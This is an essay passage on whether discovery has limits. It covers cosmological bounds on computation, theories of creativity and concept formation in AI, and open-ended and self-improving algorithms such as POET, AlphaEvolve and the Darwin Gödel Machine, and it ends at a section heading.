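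The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange results and how much of the universe anyone can use. Because cosmic expansion is accelerating, most of space is receding too fast for anyone ever to reach it. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* reports an estimate by Raphael Bousso that no single experiment can access more than about 10^122 bits.

The expansion of the universe also makes some things impossible to discover. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated that in a little over two trillion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will have stretched by a factor of more than 10^53, too much for anyone to detect. Astronomers born after that could learn about galaxies outside the supercluster only from old records.

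### Dyson's case for unlimited thought

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of thinking. He assumed that a mind can run on any suitable material and that it thinks at a speed proportional to its temperature T. Each step of thought takes energy proportional to T, so the mind uses power proportional to T². A mind at half the temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

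The difficulty is that as a body cools, the most heat it can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature T, faster than the waste heat it produces. Below a certain temperature, a continuously thinking mind would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, staying awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T but radiating heat all the time.

If T falls with time t as t^(-3/8), thinking proceeds at an average rate proportional to T × T, or t^(-3/4), and uses power in proportion to T² × T, or t^(-9/8). Over an infinite future, total thought grows without limit because its rate has an exponent above -1, while total energy use stays finite because the exponent for power is below -1. Total thought grows as t^(1/4), so ten times as much thought requires a universe 10,000 times as old. A society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about the energy the Sun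 radiates in a few hours.

Dyson saw that this would be of little use without memory. A digital memory made of a finite number of atoms can store only a finite number of bits. He suggested analogue memory, such as the angle between two stars, which a civilization could measure to more and more digits as the universe expands. Its capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time, so the civilization could keep adding to its permanent knowledge forever, but the additions would become extremely slow.

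Dyson was writing before astronomers found, in 1998, that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space that never changes. Krauss and Starkman pointed out that such a universe has a lowest temperature, roughly 2 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. Once a civilization has cooled that far, it cannot further reduce the energy each thought takes. If it could convert the entire mass of the Milky Way into energy, it could erase about 10^112 bits at that temperature before it had to stop.

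They also thought Dyson's plan would fail without a cosmological constant. A civilization can gather only a finite amount of energy and matter in any expanding universe. The alarm clocks that end its hibernation use energy and eventually break. Memory seems the most serious problem for knowledge. A machine with a finite number of states must eventually return to one it has already been in, and without new input it will then repeat itself and learn nothing new, even if it runs forever.

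Dyson answered that his argument survives if minds are analogue instead of digital. But according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he accepted that it fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes another proposal, by John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik, in which the universe expands at slightly different rates in different directions, creating temperature differences that could power a computer indefinitely.

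The answer depends heavily on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney found that in many models where the density of dark energy falls over time, the minimum temperature also keeps falling, quickly enough for Dyson's hibernation to work. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported hints that dark energy is weakening, although the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. But Freese and Kinney also concluded that memory would stay finite as long as the expansion accelerates, because the material needed to add more would be out of reach. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* concludes that knowledge must stop accumulating even if civilizations pass messages to successors forever, because there are only finitely many messages of limited size.

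On the standard picture of the universe, then, the total amount that any civilization can learn is finite. Deutsch doesn't give this much weight. He told Patel that theories of cosmology change about every decade, and he guesses that there are no such limits. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* gives this some support, since limits of this kind have moved by orders of magnitude before. Nuclear fusion, for example, gives a star over a hundred times the energy that physicists once thought the Sun had available. But limits have also become tighter, as Dyson's did in 1998. Even the finite future is very long, since Krauss and Starkman put the physical limit on a civilization's lifetime at more than 10^50 years.

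### Maturity or a permanent beginning

Technology could level off much sooner. In 2013 Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. Individual technologies have such maximums. A heat engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin cannot turn more than half its heat into work, so engineers who have reached 45% have little left to gain. A civilization would be mature when nearly all its important technologies were that close to their limits.

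Deutsch thinks people will always be at the beginning of what they can discover. In an interview that Horgan published as *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch rejected the idea of a final theory of physics and guessed that deeper theories "will always reveal still deeper problems". *The most important century is not unlikely* retells his illustration of a hotel with infinitely many rooms. Every room has more rooms numbered above it than below it, so every guest is near the beginning. The illustration assumes that knowledge is infinite and gives no reason to believe it.

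Even a final theory would leave a great deal to discover. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, has only a few lines of rules, all known since 1970. Yet people have built universal computers inside it, so by Turing's result no algorithm can predict the fate of every pattern. Bostrom's definition of maturity is compatible with this, because it concerns what a civilization can do. A mature civilization could keep proving theorems and composing music after its engines stopped improving.

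In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky argues from growth rates that the economy must approach some limit fairly soon. Growth of 2% a year doubles the economy every 35 years, so in 8,200 years it would be roughly 3 × 10^70 times as large. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

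That argument is strong for steel, food or anything else sold by weight, but much weaker for ideas, which are arrangements of matter. Even 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, have about 10^90 possible arrangements, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Nearly all of those arrangements are gibberish, though, so we can infer little from their number about how many good ideas there are.

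Stored knowledge cannot grow by 2% a year forever either. At that rate, a civilization that started with 10^24 bits would reach Bousso's 10^122 in about 11,400 years. If it instead added 10^24 bits every year, reaching the same total would take 10^98 years. Physical limits would therefore end steady percentage growth within a historical timescale, but they allow steady additions for a practically endless period.

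### Whether later discoveries would matter less

An economy's size is measured by value, which need not be proportional to the number of atoms or bits. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2009), asked why growth couldn't continue forever in virtual worlds, where everyone could preside over a private utopia. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, replies by imagining that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person for whom every second of the year is that good. With 2% growth, the economy would pass this level in a little over 9,000 years. To sustain that growth for another 1,200 years, each of these people would need a year about 20 billion times better. Karnofsky grants that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but it makes it hard to believe that creatures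 with feelings like ours could experience it.

Hanson applies the point to innovation in a passage from *The Age of Em*, reprinted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*. He accepts that the space of possible designs is effectively infinite, but he expects finding useful improvements to become "astronomically slower", first in physical technology and perhaps a little later in art and entertainment. Virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but people would soon stop caring about the extra detail.

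A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose inventors try designs at random and keep the best one so far. The second design has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of being the best yet, and the hundredth has a 1/100 chance. The expected number of best-yet designs, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. This sum grows without limit but ever more slowly, and after a trillion designs it is only about 28. Improvements never run out, but almost all new designs fail to beat the best so far. If quality has a maximum, the improvements also get smaller.

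Deutsch would object that people don't search at random. They use new explanations to decide where to look, and those explanations raise problems that nobody had foreseen. When Patel suggested that the easy discoveries were running out, Deutsch blamed the recent slowdown on academic culture. He thinks physicists would have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s if a stifling culture had not begun to take hold in theoretical physics in the 1920s. Academic culture might explain a century of slow progress, but Hanson's claim is about the next million years, during which academic culture will change many times.

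Deutsch gives a better answer when he tells Patel that, even if resources are finite, it is "still up to us" what to use them for. Hanson assumes that values stay roughly fixed, at those of "creatures similar to humans", and his argument is persuasive if they do. More than 40% of children died before the age of five in 1800, and about 4% do now, so no later discovery can save that large a share of children again. But the people of 1800 were not trying to slow ageing or to find out what dark energy is, and those who now work on such problems don't seem to regard them as minor. If what people value keeps changing as they learn, no measure fixed in advance can show whether later discoveries matter less than earlier ones.

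## Whether systems trained on human work can form new concepts

Even if there is always more to discover, an AI system that could use only the concepts in its training data would miss whatever those concepts cannot express. Several researchers argue that training AI on human text and on tasks that people set keeps it within the range of existing human ideas. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a new idea.

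### Three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to produce new and valuable ideas, and divides it into three kinds. One kind, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. An AI example came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

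In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. Any program can pair ideas at random, but telling which pairs are valuable takes wide knowledge. For example, to see why Shakespeare compares sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve, a reader has to know that both mend things. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from text, so combination now looks less difficult for computers.

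Exploratory creativity means finding new things within a fixed set of rules, such as those of a musical style or a theory of molecules. Boden's examples include BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s that rediscovered laws of physics from historical data. BACON looked for a constant or a straight-line relationship between quantities, and if it found neither, it tried ratios and products. Given the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, this kind of search eventually finds that the cube of the distance divided by the square of the year is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. But BACON's programmers had designed it to look for mathematical relationships. Boden suggests that the greatest achievement of the scientists it imitated was to ask whether nature follows mathematical patterns at all.

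Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space. For example, chemists once assumed that all organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. The nineteenth-century chemist Friedrich August Kekulé broke that rule by proposing that benzene is a ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry that the rule had excluded.

Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. Geraint Wiggins argued that changing the rules is just exploring the space of possible rules. Boden replies that transformation, unlike exploration, changes some of the starting rules, even if the method of changing them is fixed. On her account, a computer can transform a space while running the same program throughout. A machine can change rules quite easily, but finding changes worth keeping is much harder.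 Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program made random changes to the code that generated its images, sometimes putting one whole image program inside another, and the results could look nothing like the images they came from. A person had to choose which to keep, because Sims had no rule for telling good images from bad.

### Objectives fixed from outside

Deutsch thinks present AI systems cannot think, because somebody else sets their objectives. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he points out that every improvement in chess engines since Alan Turing's design of 1948 came from focusing the program more narrowly on moves likely to lead to its fixed goal. A person, by contrast, can decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or can invent a different game. Deutsch regards objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and improves as part of thinking.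 He concludes that anyone who wants to build an artificial thinker will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective.

Deutsch has kept to this view. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". He agreed, however, that a model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it had picked that problem.

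Reinforcement learning fits Deutsch's description, but a mind may not need to choose its own objectives to form new concepts. Kekulé, for example, proposed benzene's ring structure when other chemists were already asking how its atoms fit together.

Deutsch's account of human origins also poses a problem for his argument. He holds that natural selection favoured early humans who could preserve their culture by copying complicated behaviour, and that the ability to innovate brought them little or no advantage. If so, a process that selected for imitation produced minds that choose their own goals, and training a model to imitate text might conceivably do the same. Deutsch objects to evolving an artificial thinker in a virtual world because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, but he doesn't say it is impossible. His argument does show a limit on systems that work only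 on assigned problems, because they will form new concepts only when those problems require them.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss a hypothesis called the abstraction barrier. People formed concepts such as force and cause by dealing with the physical world over thousands of years. Language models received these concepts ready-made, as words, so they might be able to recombine them but not add new ones. Co-author Alexander Lerchner takes the strongest position, arguing that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts because something that has experiences must first map the physical world onto symbols.

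They illustrate the barrier by imagining a model that learns from as much text as today's models do, but only from science written before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. That is surely right, but it would also be true of any person alive in 1680. Getting from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity took 228 years, many physicists and a great deal of new evidence. A fairer test would be whether the model could take a single step that people with the same knowledge took, such as inventing calculus.

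In a 2026 position paper, Tom Zahavy argued that language models have mastered induction and are getting better at deduction, but cannot "jump" from evidence to a new set of axioms as Einstein did, according to *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026). *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* tests part of this claim with problems whose stated constraints rule out the obvious answer and allow exactly one other. In a much simpler example, most people would continue 1, 2, 4 with 8, but if the gaps must grow by one each time, the answer is 7. Several models rejected the obvious answer and found the correct one. This counts against the idea that models can only repeat familiar patterns, but the researchers supplied the constraints. A real jump requires working out what the constraints are and what sort of answer to look for, and nobody has yet tested models on that in the same way.

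*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) disputes the idea that such a step needs a body. Its example is Max Planck, who introduced energy quanta in 1900. By its account, Planck started from a mathematical consequence of classical physics, that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at high frequencies, and did not draw on bodily experience. Historians generally think he was responding to new laboratory measurements instead, but these reached him as numbers, which a computer can also read. Lerchner could answer that energy and frequency already meant something to Planck because he had lived in the physical world. That may be true, but a language model can also use symbols whose meanings people have already fixed. The example does support a weaker form of the barrier, in which new concepts often require new data about the world.

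### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang describe the problem in terms of two gaps rather than experience. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for later use, and the verifier gap is the difficulty of judging which ones to keep. To illustrate the vocabulary gap, they imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never encountered mathematics, and ask whether it would form the concept of number and reuse it elsewhere. They say that no current system does this.

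They also give a formal definition of a useful new concept, which must meet two conditions on some family of tasks. The first is amortized compression:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

Here π is the new concept and L(π) is the length of its definition. For each task f, L(f) is the length of the shortest solution that the system can find within its search budget, and L′(f) is the length of the shortest such solution once the concept is available. The definition must be shorter than the total length it saves across the whole family of tasks. The other condition, feasibility extension, requires the concept to let the system solve some tasks that it could not previously solve within the same budget.

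Suppose ten proofs take 40 symbols each, or 400 in total. Adding a 20-symbol definition shortens each proof by 5 symbols. The proofs now take 350 symbols, and the total with the definition is 370, which is 30 fewer than before. With only four proofs, the definition would leave the total unchanged, and with three it would make the total longer.

Shorter proofs are also easier to find. Suppose that proofs are written with ten different symbols, and that a program has time to check about 10^40 strings. It can try all strings of 40 symbols, but a theorem whose shortest proof has 42 symbols would take too long to prove, because there are 10^42 strings of that length. If the definition shortens this proof to 37 symbols, the program can find it, because even with the eleventh symbol that the definition adds, there are only 11^37, or about 3.4 × 10^38, strings of that length.

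A definition that shortens nothing does harm for the same reason. With it, there are 11^40 strings of 40 symbols, about 45 times as many as the program can check, so the program may fail to prove theorems that it could prove before. Real systems search far less blindly, but they can also accumulate useless concepts, and Cao and Yang recommend that they regularly discard concepts that are no longer useful.

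Taken literally, the two conditions don't fit together. Cao and Yang assign infinite length to any task that the system cannot solve. If a concept makes such a task solvable, the total length without the concept is infinite. The concept then passes the compression test however long its definition is, provided the system can now solve every task in the family. If even one task remains unsolved, the totals with and without the concept are both infinite, and the concept fails however useful it is. It would make more sense to measure compression only on tasks that the system could solve without the concept.

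The verifier gap is milder when people know what would count as success but have to wait for the result, as in a drug trial. Patel gives an extreme case in *Michael Nielsen*. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. His critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. They had the right test, but nobody managed to measure the shift until 1838.

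In the severe form, existing tests miss most of a concept's value because nobody can yet state the problems it will help with. Girolamo Cardano used square roots of negative numbers in 1545 and thought them as useless as they were subtle. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli found a use for them. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the solution 4, but the standard formula gives it as

∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

Bombelli showed that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add to 4. Mathematicians could therefore see some of the concept's value in a problem they already had. But much more of its value became clear centuries later in fields such as quantum mechanics, which nobody in 1572 could have described.

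Existing standards can also rank a better idea below a worse one. As Patel notes in *Terence Tao*, Copernicus's model of circular orbits round the Sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. A system rewarded only for predicting where the planets will appear would have rejected Copernicus's model. Proof checkers are similarly limited, because they accept any valid proof, whether or not it contains an idea that others can use. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* makes this point about AI-generated proofs.

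In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), Boden argued that ideas from a transformed conceptual space need at least partly new kinds of evaluation. One of her examples is the Automated Mathematician, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s to look for interesting mathematical concepts. It had rules for judging what was interesting, but it produced far more useless items than powerful ideas. Lenat later found that much of its success came from its programming language, in which random changes often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. Cao and Yang suggest that a system could start with a rough proxy for a concept's value, such as how much the concept compresses the data, and correct it whenever real results arrive.

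### Whether recombination is enough

People, too, may only recombine what they already have. The economist W. Brian Arthur, whom Cao and Yang cite, argues that new technology largely recombines existing components and practices. Even Kekulé's ring joins two familiar ideas, a chain of carbon atoms and a closed curve. Cao and Yang answer that somebody must first have invented the units being combined.

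Their own definition weakens this answer. They measure a concept by how long its definition is in the old language, so any concept that passes can already be expressed in that language, at greater length. For example, "prime number" can be replaced with "whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself". On this definition, a system that recombines existing concepts well enough and keeps the useful results would close the vocabulary gap.

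Recombination is a weaker reply to the abstraction barrier. Physicists could perhaps have put together the idea of radioactivity from words they already knew, but they had no reason to until 1896, when Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts had darkened a wrapped photographic plate.

Program-learning systems already build new concepts by recombination. DreamCoder, as Cao and Yang describe it, solves tasks by writing programs, then turns fragments that recur in its solutions into functions and adds them to a library for later tasks. It also trains its own models on the results. For example, if many solutions contain a fragment that picks the largest number from a list, such a system can make that fragment a single function. A program for sorting lists then becomes much shorter, because it only has to apply this function repeatedly to the numbers that remain. Another system, Stitch, extracts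 such functions from large collections of programs.

Cao and Yang accept that DreamCoder shows a machine can partly close the vocabulary gap. They object that it works only in narrow formal languages, on a fixed range of tasks and with a human-supplied test of success, so it doesn't address the verifier gap or Deutsch's complaint. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, adds that concepts learned this way don't transfer well. A person who understands rotation can apply it to physical objects, diagrams and mental images, but the survey describes learned functions as tuned parameters that systems cannot carry over to new domains.

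Language models cover far more domains, but Cao and Yang point out that a concept formed in one conversation disappears when the conversation ends. This limitation seems less basic, because a system can store the concept, and human concepts also outlast their inventors mainly through writing.

The abstraction barrier applies most clearly to systems that learn only from human text, and Genewein and colleagues point to self-play, simulation and experiments as other sources of data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. Its network suggested moves, a search improved on the suggestions, and the network then learned from the improved choices. A team led by Lisa Schut later extracted patterns from AlphaZero's network that were unusual in human play and showed examples to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then found more of the moves based on those patterns than before. The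 sample is tiny, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had formed concepts that people lacked but could learn.

Chess has a complete set of rules, whereas nature has to be investigated by experiment. Boden describes a University of Sussex project that used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator in real hardware. The algorithm instead produced a primitive radio receiver, which picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour also depended on a soldering iron that somebody had left plugged in. The researchers had given the algorithm no information about radio waves, so the ability to detect them came from contact with the physical world. But the circuit only responded to radio waves, and people had to explain what it was doing. Genewein and colleagues add that chemical reactions and living organisms run at their own speed, so even a system that formed concepts from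 experiments might do so no faster than the experiments allow.

More data does little to answer Deutsch, since reinforcement learning ties a system even more closely to a reward that somebody else chose. More data does help with the milder form of the verifier gap, where the right test exists but results arrive slowly. It doesn't help with the severe form, for which people have no general method either. According to Cao and Yang, scientists cope partly because many of them follow their curiosity in different directions and preserve apparently useless ideas until somebody finds a use for them. A large population of AI agents could do the same if the people running it were willing to pay for work whose value nobody could yet measure.

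## Algorithms designed to keep producing new things

Since about 1990, researchers have written programs meant to keep inventing without a final goal. Many of these programs store results that seem useless, in case they help later. A random number generator also never runs out of new sequences, so judging these programs requires a way to tell continuing invention from output that is merely new.

### A definition that includes the observer

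Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers. The observer studies the artifacts up to time t and uses them to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

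Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if an observer stops studying at time t, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that studying for longer makes any given future artifact easier to predict. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but learning each theory would help the student predict the next.

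A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. The observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and after that, frames far in the future are no harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict later ones.

A Go program would also fail the novelty condition for an observer who already knew the perfect strategy, because the observer could predict how each new version would do against that strategy and none would be a surprise. Human professionals, however, kept losing to new versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo even after studying the old ones, and their play improved as they studied. AlphaGo was therefore open-ended for them, though only within Go.

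The two conditions also admit some things that nobody would call creative. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right at each toss of a coin, and the observer predicts that it will stay where it is. After t tosses, the average squared error in predicting the position at toss T is T − t. After 10 tosses, the error is 10 for the 20th position and 100 for the 110th, so the novelty condition holds. Watching until the 15th toss reduces the error for the 20th position from 10 to 5, so the learnability condition holds as well. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose a loss that reflects what is interesting. An observer who cared about explanations would choose a loss that ignores the counter, but as the attempts to score explanations showed, such a loss is hard to write down.

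A system can meet both conditions and still stagnate. For example, if the counter's average squared step halves each time, both conditions hold, but the surprises shrink towards zero.

In practice, Hughes and colleagues attach a time limit to their definition of open-endedness. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world, kept gaining unexpected abilities for about a month before its progress began to level off. The researchers call AdA open-ended with a horizon of one month.

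They also argue that any superintelligence must be open-ended. A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot keep surprising an observer who has learned its patterns, and written records seldom show in full how people made their discoveries. They conclude that a superintelligence would have to form its own hypotheses, test them against evidence and learn from the results.

If the tasks of a superintelligence include research, this is close to true by definition, because a system that stopped making discoveries would eventually fall behind scientists who continued. It is less convincing for a fixed list of tasks, because a system could diagnose diseases and design bridges better than anyone alive without ever changing how it does either. The definition also implies that a superintelligence would stop being open-ended for people once they could no longer follow its work. Hughes and colleagues accept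 this, but Deutsch would expect people to catch up given enough time.

### How a goal can block discovery

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested the value of goals in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots in a maze. Over many generations, an evolutionary algorithm copied the neural networks that controlled the most successful robots, making small random changes each time. In the ordinary version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the exit when its time ran out.

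The harder of their two mazes had a dead end close to the exit, and the correct route at first led away from the exit. Robots that drove into the dead end therefore scored well, while robots that started along the correct route scored badly and left few descendants. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive because improving the score leads away from the solution.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit. It scored each robot by the average distance from where it stopped to the nearest places where other robots had stopped. Once many robots had stopped in the dead end, stopping there again scored close to zero, so the search spread to other parts of the maze. Novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the search that aimed for the exit and 4 for a search that chose parents at random.

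The maze was built to be deceptive, so these counts don't show that goals are usually harmful. Novelty search also benefited from the walls, which limited where the robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering off in any direction, and the method lost most of its advantage.

They argue more broadly that the steps towards an important invention often don't resemble it. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephony, and the tubes later made electronic computers possible. Someone in 1900 who funded only devices that looked like progress towards a computer would probably have funded better mechanical calculators.

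### Programs that set their own tasks

A system that solves every task it has must get new ones from somewhere. In 2019 Rui Wang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune built POET, which invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while it trains them. It starts with one walker on nearly flat ground and then repeats these steps:

1. It trains each walker on its own course.
2. From time to time it copies some courses with small changes, such as a wider gap or a higher stump.
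3. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those least like earlier courses.
4. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and a visitor that does better replaces the resident.

The last step can produce better walkers. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle without standing up fully. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand. When the copy returned to the flat course, it outperformed the shuffling walker. POET also produced walkers for courses so hard that training on them directly had failed.

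Hughes and colleagues consider POET open-ended for a human observer, because its random changes bring novelty and are small enough to be learnable. But they expect it to level off once its walkers can cross every terrain its software can generate.

Later systems use language models to get past this limit. OMNI uses a model to choose which learnable tasks would interest a person, so that the agent doesn't spend its time on endless trivial variations. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, has a model write the code for new environments, which can contain almost anything a program can simulate. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes both systems' standard as human-aligned interestingness. This standard helps direct the search, but the model learned it from human writing, so it may miss ideas whose value people have not yet recognized.

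### Rewriting programs with a language model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve needs a goal, but it pursues that goal with a varied population of programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any result. The system picks a program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with other earlier programs and their scores. The model proposes edits, the function scores the edited program, and promising programs go back into the database, which keeps different kinds of good programs as well as the best one.

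Its best-known result is about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method that uses 48, for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a large matrix can be divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block can be divided again. For n×n matrices, the work grows roughly as n^2.807 with 49 multiplications and as n^2.792 with 48. According to Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, 48 is still the record, and a method with 48 now exists for rational numbers too.

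Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record. AlphaEvolve did worse when the team gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results.

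People still do much of the work of defining success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the goals and hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments, because AlphaEvolve has to score its candidates automatically.

Later work on large matrices shows the difference between improving a method and replacing it. Mathematicians want the smallest exponent ω such that multiplying n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps. For decades the best bounds came from refining one approach, the laser method. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used AlphaEvolve for the last stage of another refinement, which lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. OpenAI then started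 from identities for multiplying polynomials and proved that ω is at most 2.25, a reduction about 750 times as large. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turns this proof into an explicit algorithm, though one far too slow for practical use. However well AlphaEvolve scored, it could not have left the laser method, because the optimization problem it was working on was part of that method.

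In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. A typical run made a few large gains and was otherwise flat. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, and this share grew during nearly every run. Changes to a program's structure were more likely than most to raise its score, but the systems spent more of their effort adjusting numbers. On mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their numbers, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program of the whole run, so much of the apparent invention was tuning. Each run had only 100 steps, and longer searches might do better.

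### Agents that rewrite themselves

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the software around it. At each step it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

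After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights never changed, and the gains came from additions such as better editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The gains also carried over to a newer model. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

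The archive served the same purpose as novelty search. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have dropped them. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), goes further by basing its choices on how well an agent's descendants do.

Coding is a convenient case, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. An agent that improved at poetry would not. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a handwritten procedure for deciding what to change, which the agents could not edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite. These are the median test scores from five runs:

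| Version | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Designing rewards for a simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |

The initial score of zero overstates the gain on papers, since the first agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The hyperagents' advantage over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but they didn't need that adaptation. The researchers also applied the evolved improvement procedures to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. Within 50 attempts, these procedures produced much better graders, while the original procedure produced almost no improvement. This suggests that the agents had learned something general about how to improve.

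Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or accelerating improvement. The tasks and language models stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. These systems therefore resemble a chess engine more than a science until something also supplies new tasks, as POET does.

### Why artificial worlds level off

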